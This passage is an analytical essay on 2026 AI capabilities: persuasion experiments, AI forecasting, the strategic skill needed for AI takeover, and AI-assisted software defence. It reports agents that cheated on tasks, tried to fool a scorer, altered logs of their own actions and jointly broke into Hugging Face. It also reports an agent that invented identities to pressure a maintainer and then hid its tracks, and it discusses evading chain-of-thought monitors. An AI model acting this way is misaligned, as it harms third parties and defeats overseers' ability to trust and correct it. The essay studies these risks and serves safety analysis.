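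The effect of better pretraining in 2026 is almost untested. The 2026 study included only one OpenAI model from after the company's pretraining sped up, GPT-5.4.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

The 2026 study consisted of four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, paid volunteers rated a British policy proposal, chatted by text with a person or a leading AI model without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. The table gives each group's effect relative to that control.

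| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

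Much of AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, though it was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. It also made fewer fact-checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37. So AI seems to have won by supplying more arguments, which may help less in a spoken conversation.

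In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. AI's effect was 3.2 times as large, up from "nearly 3x" in the version of the paper that Linch quotes. This ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence between the two effects is more certain, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

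Linch thinks the paper overstates this result, because decisions about fractions of a pound may not generalise to real donations. This is a good objection, since people may give away a small windfall more easily than their savings. The canvassers were also typing to strangers, while fundraisers often work face to face.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among people who responded, typically about ten months after their conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. After four and a half months, neither AI's nor the human persuaders' effect on donations was still detectable. This fits the prediction that AI would get better at winning an argument sooner than at changing beliefs permanently. Nobody knows whether repeated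 conversations would make the effect last.

Other experiments support the finding that AI can shift political views, but they provide less evidence that it persuades better than experts. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points toward Kamala Harris before the 2024 American election. In Canada and Poland, they moved opposition supporters by up to ten points. One of the senior researchers, David Rand, also worked on the 2025 British study, so this wasn't a fully independent replication. Hölbling and colleagues' review of seven studies (2025), which Linch cites, found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans, but it covers earlier models.

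### Persuasive models make more false claims

The settings that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. In the 2025 study, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when its instructions stressed facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or about 6.6, were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, of which 16.0%, or about 0.9, were inaccurate.

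False claims don't seem to be more persuasive than true ones. When researchers told a large open model to invent information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. A model that has to produce many facts quickly may simply get more of them wrong.

Listeners rarely notice when a persuader makes false claims. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied.

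Training a model only to persuade can make the problem worse. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded small models only for shifting a simulated listener's beliefs. With stubborn listeners, the models went from about one invented claim per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps. Automatic fact-checking agreed well with professional fact-checkers in the 2025 study, so a developer could use it to penalise false claims during training, though a propagandist would have little reason to do so.

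### From one conversation to an election

Experiments pay people for their attention, while a campaign has to win the attention of people who are busy or uninterested. Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, regards persuasiveness as the easy part. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. AI makes writing the messages almost free, but it reduces the total cost by only a quarter to a half.

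American campaigns tried AI conversations in the November 2026 midterm elections. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one Democratic firm sent more than 3 million texts, which led to more than 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 for every 100 texts. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied. Of those, 10–20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is longer than most people in the experiments talked.

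Tadepalli argues that there is no sign of AI persuasion working outside experiments. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of that, then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because advertisements aren't conversations and polls can be wrong for many reasons. He also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Those operations used much weaker models, but better models wouldn't have given them an audience.

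An experimental effect applies only to voters who talk to the chatbot, so multiplying it by the whole electorate, a common mistake, overstates the number of changed votes. Rand told AFP that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland changed how they intended to vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. If 1.2% of an electorate of a million have the conversation, 12,000 people talk to the chatbot and, at the higher rate, 1,200 change their intention. Applying that rate to the whole electorate would give 100,000. If a third to a half of the effect lasts a month, as Rand reports from follow-ups in the United States and Britain, 400 to 600 changed intentions remain. Some of those people won't vote, and a rival chatbot may win others back.

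A few hundred votes can decide a very close election, but they are about 0.05% of this electorate, not 10%. Making the chatbot twice as persuasive would double the number of votes, while getting every voter to talk to it would multiply that number by more than 80. The chatbot's reach therefore has far more room to grow than its persuasiveness.

### Whether the risk is underrated

Experiments may also understate what AI can do, because ethics rules limit how much researchers can let it deceive people. Linch compares two tests based on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-4o's arguments ranked at about the 78th percentile of human ones. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum itself, and those accounts reached about the 98th percentile. The accounts used invented identities, including a trauma counsellor and a rape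 victim, and real manipulators would have no reason to avoid such lies.

Linch nevertheless places current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in a broad sense, which includes building relationships and influencing crowds. That judgement rests more on the lack of visible effects in the world than on the experiments. In 2025, before most of this evidence appeared, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories of severe risk it tracks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, draws a more urgent conclusion from the 2026 study, writing in Import AI (2026) that society will have to choose what to do with the technology and that not choosing is also a choice.

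The sceptics are probably right about campaigns that have to approach strangers. Their argument is much weaker where people are already paying attention, as they are to a chatbot they use every day or an AI agent they supervise. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and that the companies that run them could decide which positions the models argue for. A company that did this would already have an audience, and could reach the same people often enough to make up for the fading effect.

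Low response rates also do little to stop fraud. A swindler who got 35,000 conversations from 3 million texts would need only a few to end in a large payment.

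## Judging whether AI has the strategic and social skill to take control from humans

To take control from humans, an AI system would have to get hold of computers, money or institutions that people depend on, and keep them while people tried to take them back. It would probably need to plan over months, hide its plans, recruit helpers and predict what its opponents would do.

### The safety-margin argument

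Strategic and social skills are hard to practise with an automatic check. Nobody can run a government a thousand times to find out which alliances last, and a lie that works today may fail next year. If most progress keeps coming from checkable tasks, AI should become excellent at software well before it becomes good at political scheming. Until then, it could do much useful work, and any attempt to take over would be clumsy enough for people to notice and stop. This argument extends CSIS's point that training favours skills that are easy to check.

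An AI system could still be dangerous even if its strategic skill lags behind its skill at mathematics and coding. The endgame may be the weakest part of a grandmaster's chess and still be good enough to beat almost everyone. The danger depends on how the system's strategic skill compares with that of the people it has to outwit, who may be busy or not paying attention.

Weak strategic and social skills might not stop AI from taking control, for several other reasons. If the systems that matter run on software, technical skill might be enough. Thousands of copies of a model might compensate for each copy's lack of cunning. AI might speed up research until developers learn to train the lagging skills. Some strategic skills may also be easier to practise than they seem, because forecasts, games and markets all produce a score. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) doubt that technical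 skills will develop separately from the others. They think the growth that improves coding might also bring deception and manipulation, and that a system that writes better code might write code to copy itself.

### Forecasting as practice for strategy

A planner has to predict what other people will do, and events eventually show whether a prediction was right. Ben Turtel, who runs the AI forecasting company LightningRod, calls prediction "inherently verifiable" in *AI Is Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). His company trained a model on 100,000 past forecasting questions.

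A developer can test a model's forecasting without waiting for the outcome by using past events. The developer gives the model only information from before an event, asks for a forecast and compares it with what happened. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* points out that the developer can then wipe the model's memory and try the same question with different instructions, which no human forecaster can do. The method works only if the model didn't learn the outcome from its training text.

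AI forecasting improved rapidly between 2025 and 2026. The results in the table come from *AI Is Learning to Predict the Future*, Hindustan Times, the forecasting platform Metaculus, and Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen.

| Period | Test | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | Team of bots against professional forecasters, 93 questions | Score of −20.0 (95% interval −28.6 to −11.4) |
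| Summer 2025 | Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament | Best AI eighth of 549 |
| January to May 2026 | Team of bots against ten professionals, 99 questions | Score of −1.3 (−4.9 to 2.4) |
| Spring 2026 | Metaculus Cup | Best AI third |
| July 2026 | ForecastBench, a changing set of questions | Statistically level with the best human forecasters |
| Summer 2026 | Metaculus Cup | AI first, second and fifth |

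In the team contests, a score of zero means the two sides did equally well. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave to what actually happened. The bots' average on such questions rose from −14.8 to −2.5. If the professionals had given the true outcome a 70% chance, a score of −14.8 would mean the bots had given it about 60%, and a score of −2.5 would mean they had given it about 68%.

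The bots did better as a team than individually. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the spring contest. The winning bot's maker lists GPT-5 among the models it used, and the best of Metaculus's own bots ran on GPT-5.1. Both models came out before OpenAI's pretraining sped up, so later training and better supporting software probably produced much of the gain.

The Cup win is less impressive than it sounds. A Cup has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, so luck matters a lot. Many entrants also answer only some of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one simple bot finished 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. Among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, it also ranked 33rd, below the middle. The near-tie with the professionals is better evidence,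 because both teams answered the same 99 questions.

AI may also be winning at forecasting without much of what people call judgement. *Tetlock Among the Machines* maintains that AI's judgement is generally worse than a person's, but concludes that forecasting needs less judgement than its author had assumed. A model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Such thorough research also helps with planning, but it works best when the answer is in public documents, which usually don't reveal an opponent's private intentions.

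### From predicting events to choosing actions

Planning requires predicting what would happen if the planner did one thing instead of another, which is harder than ordinary forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it around November 2025. Researchers in the field think AI is still behind the best human forecasters but expect it to improve gradually.

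Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a planner. If a government evacuates a coast, many houses there will probably be destroyed, because governments evacuate when a hurricane is coming. A forecaster can predict the damage correctly without learning whether evacuation causes it. Training a model to identify causes is also hard because, as with the letter about the price cut, we only ever see the result of one course of action.

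Strategy does offer some checkable practice, in games. A program can return to the same position and try a different move, and it can score the result by counting the points in Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, or the money in a simulated shop's account. It is less clear how much this would teach a model about real politics, because a game lists every legal move, while people in a real struggle can change the rules, walk away or call in someone the model has never heard of.

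Markets test AI forecasting against real opponents, with real money. The AI company FutureSearch bets on a prediction market where its system disagrees with the price, and it earned 6% on $100,000 between June and September 2026. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, according to Hindustan Times. That is almost 16 doublings, and someone who staked everything on even bets would win 16 in a row about once in 65,000 tries. A market with several hundred thousand gamblers could therefore produce a few such winners by luck. Luck is probably not the whole explanation, because the developer was already working on a strong forecasting system, but FutureSearch's modest return is a more useful guide to what AI can reliably earn.

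### What 1,200 agents did in July 2026

The largest known case of AI agents pursuing a joint plan happened by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 found an unapproved way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at the research group Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

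Many of the agents had tasks that may have had no solution. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they wrote in their chains of thought that an automatic scorer would also check how they had got it, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer.

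That seems to be why they attacked Hugging Face. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in learning about the scorer, and this was the main motive for about 60. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI system classified their motives, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the results closely.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the answer, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they already had, and their campaign did not improve their scores.

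The agents nevertheless worked together remarkably well. They divided up the work, and one that was running out of time passed its notes to another with far more time left. That second agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments posted on the message board while it was active. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. This is the best evidence so far that many copies can make up for the limits of a single copy.

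The group was much worse at handling setbacks and disagreements. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead. Others ignored requests to pause and got in each other's way. Early on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. The attack then faded. After Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents, one guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. A competent human conspirator would have expected to lose access and planned for it.

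Extra copies also don't correct a mistake they all share. The agents had read the same paper about the test and drawn the same wrong conclusion from it. A thousand copies of one model provide a lot of labour and persistence but little independent judgement.

The humans performed poorly too. OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May, during an earlier training run, and a team there noticed some of the activity in late May. Staff who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't realise what it meant. Their repairs happened to erase the message board, but agents rebuilt it within days. A security alert finally exposed the activity on 19 July. The agents had therefore misbehaved on and off for more than two months, even though they seemed to have little interest in hiding from people.

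The details warrant caution. OpenAI chose the dates that the outside investigators covered, and the questions the two sides agreed on did not include whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. About 5% of the agents had run on the same model, and Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that the model misled them. They also worry that its summaries made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was.

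### Deceiving a scorer and deceiving a person

Grey and Segerie define deception as a mismatch between what a model's internal state suggests and what it outputs, which excludes cases where a model merely surprises people. Some of the agents in the July incident meet this definition. Of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied, at least 20% showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained altered entries, though as far as the investigators could tell, these were all small tests. The agents aimed to fool the automatic scorer and rarely wrote about fooling people, but altered records could also mislead human investigators, who rely on them.

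A test by AISI later that month produced deception aimed at people. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code.

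The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent either to deceive anyone or not to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to think the task had no permitted solution.

The agent researched its target and adapted when challenged, so it had some of the skills that proponents of the safety-margin argument consider distant, but it wasn't good enough to get past one careful person. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. If any target will do, an agent can also keep trying new ones. If 95% of maintainers would refuse, an agent that approached 50 of them independently would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one who agreed.

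Both cases are also relevant to situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and its circumstances, such as whether it is taking a test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reasoned at length about how OpenAI would score them and got it wrong. AISI doesn't know when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and its analysis so far is mixed. Poor situational awareness would weaken a deliberate attempt to take control, but it can also cause harm, because an agent that mistakes real people for characters in an exercise has less reason to avoid hurting them.

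### Ability and inclination

A model's ability is what it can do when it tries, and its inclination is how readily it tries. CSIS makes a similar distinction, saying that a model can be dangerous or misaligned without being both. For example, an obedient model that helps a criminal is dangerous but not misaligned.

After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises computer systems during the same kind of hacking exercise. OpenAI says the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. The model still has the same skills, so most of the drop is presumably because it is less inclined to compromise systems.

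A low rate can still produce many incidents. If an agent attempts something harmful in 10% of runs and better instructions cut that to 0.1%, a company that runs a million such tasks will still see about 1,000 attempts.

AISI's counts also measure inclination more than ability. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, but this difference doesn't show that Mythos 5 is better at deception. The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

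If a model doesn't try to do something, its ability to do it remains unknown. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security, and the first agent complied. The fact that the agents didn't manipulate anyone is therefore poor evidence that they couldn't have. The same is true of hiding from people, which they seldom tried to do.

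Some agents declined to join the attack, but most of those that recognised it as outside their task continued anyway. A handful considered alerting a human, but Wijk and colleagues found none that did.

AI agents have already caused harm that no human asked for, since Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion and lost some private data. Nobody has shown that agents can hold on to power, which would require keeping important resources for a long time while people who know about the agents try to remove them. The agents in July were trying to get a passing score, and there is no sign that they had plans beyond that.

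### How much strategy it would take

An AI system might not need to outwit a government if people had already given it most of what it needed to take control. Developers increasingly use agents to write code, run experiments and monitor other agents. Such an agent already has many of the rungs on CSIS's ladder, including access, computing power and the trust of its colleagues. It could try to influence how the company trains the next generation of models, which would then have even more access. This route would require little social skill and few human allies, at least at first. Later, the system would still need electricity and replacements for broken chips, so it would have to keep people cooperating or control machines that could do the work.

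But the agents would need to stay hidden, possibly for months. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring, which reads agents' chains of thought, would have raised the alarm about the agents that broke into Hugging Face more than a day before the break-in. Those agents wrote their intentions in plain language. An agent that planned without writing anything incriminating would be much harder to catch. Agents have rarely tried to hide from people, so there is little evidence of how well they could do it.

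Concealment is easier to practise than most social skills, because a monitor either raises an alarm or doesn't. If a developer penalised a model in training whenever the monitor raised an alarm, the training would reinforce both good behaviour and any bad behaviour that the monitor missed. The safety-margin argument is therefore weakest for concealment, the skill that this route depends on most.

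Faster research could shorten the time before AI's social and strategic skills become dangerous. METR's central estimates imply that AI increases Anthropic's overall pace by a factor of roughly 1.7. If social and strategic skills sped up by the same factor, and would have taken four more years to become dangerous at the old pace, they would instead take about two years and four months. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, so the figure may not apply to skills that nobody knows how to grade.

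Forecasting shows how fast things can change once somebody does know. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. By November, Astral Codex Ten judged that specialised systems had caught up with the best humans on ordinary questions, and expected general models such as ChatGPT and Claude to do so by the end of the year.

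## Counting the defensive gains from proofs and secure code

The estimates so far have mostly counted what AI adds for attackers. Defenders can use the same models, and in software the two sides need nearly the same skills. Engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that developers use to confine AI agents. It escaped three times, the last time by finding and combining three unknown flaws, according to Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*. The software's makers could use such findings to repair flaws that an intruder could otherwise use to break in.

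Repair is also fairly easy to check. After the fix, a developer can rerun the attack to confirm that it fails, then run the ordinary tests to see whether anything else broke. RLVR should therefore improve repair about as quickly as it improves attack, at least for the work that happens inside a computer.

### How to subtract defence from offence

Counting fixes overstates how much protection they give, because an attacker needs only one remaining flaw. Suppose a company's systems contain ten usable flaws and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If better AI raises the chance per flaw to 50%, the chance of finding at least one rises to 99.9%. Fixing five of the ten flaws lowers that only to 97%. Defenders have to fix nine to get it down to 50%, slightly below the original 65%.

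The example assumes that every flaw is equally hard to find. If attackers and defenders use similar models, defenders will tend to fix the flaws that attackers would have found first, so each fix is worth more than in the example.

Finding new flaws also does little against attacks that don't need them, such as the AI-driven attacks the NCSC saw in late 2026. Installing existing fixes could stop some of those attacks, but no fix stops an intruder who has a stolen password.

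### Finding and repairing flaws

From 2023 to 2025 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the contest, explains that the systems worked on real C and Java projects in which the organisers had planted flaws. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 across 63 challenges, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*.

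DARPA reports that the systems found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70 planted flaws, which lowers the rates to 77% and 61%, but the improvement is large either way. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They wrote 11 patches for such flaws, all in Java rather than C, the language of most operating systems. After the final, DARPA offered prizes for work on important real software, and the finalists had found 83 more flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Google DeepMind said in October 2025 that a similar tool, its repair agent CodeMender, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, with people reviewing each one first.

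The programmes of 2026 are much larger. In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft but not to the public (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month, roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

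OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, gives vetted defenders models that refuse fewer security requests. Its Patch the Planet program pays security engineers to work with open-source maintainers. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) also gives results for Codex Security, a tool that had scanned more than 30,000 codebases by June. Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed. An automatic process had classified more than 500,000 as fixed, which is weaker evidence.

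The table compares the open-source work, using Anthropic's public dashboard and Trail of Bits' count for Patch the Planet. The May figures for reports and fixes come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

| Programme | Date in 2026 | Found | Reported to maintainers | Fixed | Fixed as share of reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Anthropic | 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
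| Patch the Planet | 5 November | 2,055 | 2,055 | 472 | 23% |

"Found" has different meanings in these counts, and Anthropic uses it for everything its models flag, most of which still awaits human review. Anthropic (2026) reports that outside firms and the company itself had checked 6,376 candidates by November and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. The confirmed total includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws the maintainers don't intend to fix. Reviewers start with the findings that look most serious, so the 94% rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates.

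In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, compared Anthropic's claims with its published records. He found 202 fixes in the ledger when Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings he could compare as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five reports and confirmed one as a vulnerability.

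In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier objects to having to take the company's word for so much and calls its refusal to release details a big problem. Anthropic has a good reason for some of this secrecy, since describing an unrepaired flaw shows attackers where to look. The number of fixes is the most useful figure for outsiders because anyone can inspect an open-source fix, although a fix protects only the people who install it.

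### Why repairs fall behind

Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day to maintainers, who fixed just over three a day. The number of reported but unfixed flaws rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460, even though the share fixed doubled. If reports stopped now, maintainers would need almost four years at that pace to fix the rest. The true pace is probably faster, because Anthropic misses some fixes that projects release without an announcement.

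Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year.

Companies can fix their own code faster. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Patch the Planet tries to give open-source projects similar help by having engineers check the findings and write the fixes. Its 23% figure is encouraging, but its backlog of unfixed issues is growing. From 25 October to 5 November, the programme reported 60 more issues and projects accepted six more fixes.

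A fix can also break something else. Trail of Bits reviewed more than 130 of its accepted changes and found that they introduced 21 new faults, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026). None of the faults weakened a security protection. But if up to one change in six causes a problem, a hospital or bank has good reason to test an update before installing it, which takes time.

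Newer tools take on more of this work. OpenAI's Red Team agents, released to early users in November, can retest a flaw after someone writes a fix, and its Defense Factory agents draft fixes for engineers to review (Help Net Security, *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes*, 2026). The company has promised $1 billion in subsidised access for essential services and organisations with few resources.

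Access is still limited, and vetting is hard to get right. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that only "thousands" of professionals take part in Daybreak. One of them, Max Justicz, found a flaw in two hours that could have let attackers take over servers running the Ubuntu operating system. He had joined by uploading a photo of his driving licence, and a criminal could probably do the same. He also thinks OpenAI has since made his version worse at finding flaws. Such stricter limits hold back honest defenders, while attackers can use open models with the safeguards removed.

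### Moving old code to safer languages

Developers can also remove a whole class of flaws at once. Many flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for it, or keeps using memory it has already freed. Going by the dashboard's own labels, about two-thirds of the roughly 90 official vulnerability records on Anthropic's dashboard in November were for memory errors. The share would be lower in software that contains less C. In the programming language Rust, the compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects most code that could misuse freed memory, and the finished program stops if it tries to read or write outside a list.

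Rewriting old software used to be too expensive for most projects. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to move Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the port of 535,496 lines took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at customer prices, or 31 cents a line. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, with two reviewers for each copy that wrote code.

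The job was unusually easy to check. At one stage the compiler produced a list of about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. Bun also had about 60,000 tests written in a third language, so they could run unchanged on the new version. Sumner merged the code only after every test passed. By contrast, a bank's 30-year-old payment system may have few tests and nobody who remembers what it should do in rare cases, so a port could introduce errors that nobody notices.

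The new version fixes 128 bugs, though many of them affect reliability more than security. For example, a program that ran 2,000 builds in a row used 6,745 megabytes of memory before the port and 609 after it. One of the 19 faults that the port introduced is more relevant to security. The agents copied an old counting mistake into the new code, where Rust stopped the program instead of letting it write past the end of a list, an error that can let an attacker take over. Sumner notes that Zig would also have stopped the program if his team had used its safer build setting on every system.

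Nobody has published a count of Bun's security flaws before and after the port, so we can't tell how much harder Bun has become to attack. About 4% of the Rust code is in "unsafe" blocks, where the programmer is responsible for some checks the compiler normally makes, and Bun still relies on large components written in C and C++. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. There is some outside evidence that the port is in use, since Willison (2026) found the new version in his copy of Claude Code.

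Rust can't prevent mistakes in a program's logic. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificate a website uses to prove its identity. Code can accept a forged certificate without making any memory errors, so a faithful port to Rust would have copied the flaw.

### What a proof guarantees

Formal verification can rule out mistakes in logic as well. The programmer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and a proof that the program meets it. A proof assistant then checks every step of the proof. The best known proof assistant is Lean, which its creator first built to certify software and which mathematicians also use.

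Suppose a clinic numbers its patient records from 0 to `last`. If someone asks for a number above `last`, the function below returns `last`, so the program never reads past the end of the list.

```
def clamp (i last : Nat) : Nat :=
  if i ≤ last then i else last

theorem clamp_in_range (i last : Nat) :
    clamp i last ≤ last := by
  unfold clamp
  split
  · assumption
  · exact Nat.le_refl last
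```

The first two lines are the program. The specification is `clamp i last ≤ last`, so the result must never exceed the last valid number. The proof expands the function's definition and splits into two cases. If the requested number is in range, the function returns it, and it is at most `last` by assumption. Otherwise the function returns `last`, which can't exceed itself. The proof covers every pair of numbers, whereas a test would try only a few.

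A proof assistant also makes an unreliable proof writer useful. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) imagines an AI that gets each step of an argument right 99% of the time. It would get a whole 1,000-step proof right only about 0.004% of the time, but Lean would automatically reject the faulty attempts.

AI was already fairly good at writing simple verified programs in 2025. Bursuc and colleagues, in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), gave models specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny finds many proof steps automatically, which probably explains part of the difference. These models are more than a year old, so the figures are only a starting point for estimating what late-2026 models can do.

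### When a proved program is still wrong

A proof guarantees only what somebody wrote in the specification. A version of `clamp` that always returned 0 would satisfy the specification above, even though every doctor at the clinic would see the first patient's record. The programmer could add a requirement that the function return any valid number unchanged. The original function meets that requirement too, but a doctor who asks for a record that doesn't exist still sees the last patient's private file, when the program should have reported an error.

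Lean can't detect this fault, because the mistake is in the clinic's description of what it wanted. Engineers use the term "specification gap" for the difference between what a specification requires and what people need. A proof also relies on assumptions about everything outside it, such as the processor and the staff who hold the passwords.

Writing a good specification is mostly a judgement task. If AI gets much better at proofs, more of the remaining errors will be in specifications. The wolfSSL case suggests that proofs could help soonest where the specification is short, stable and agreed on by nearly everyone, such as "Accept a certificate only if a trusted authority signed it." Nobody could write a comparable specification for a whole hospital system.

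### What machine-checked mathematics adds

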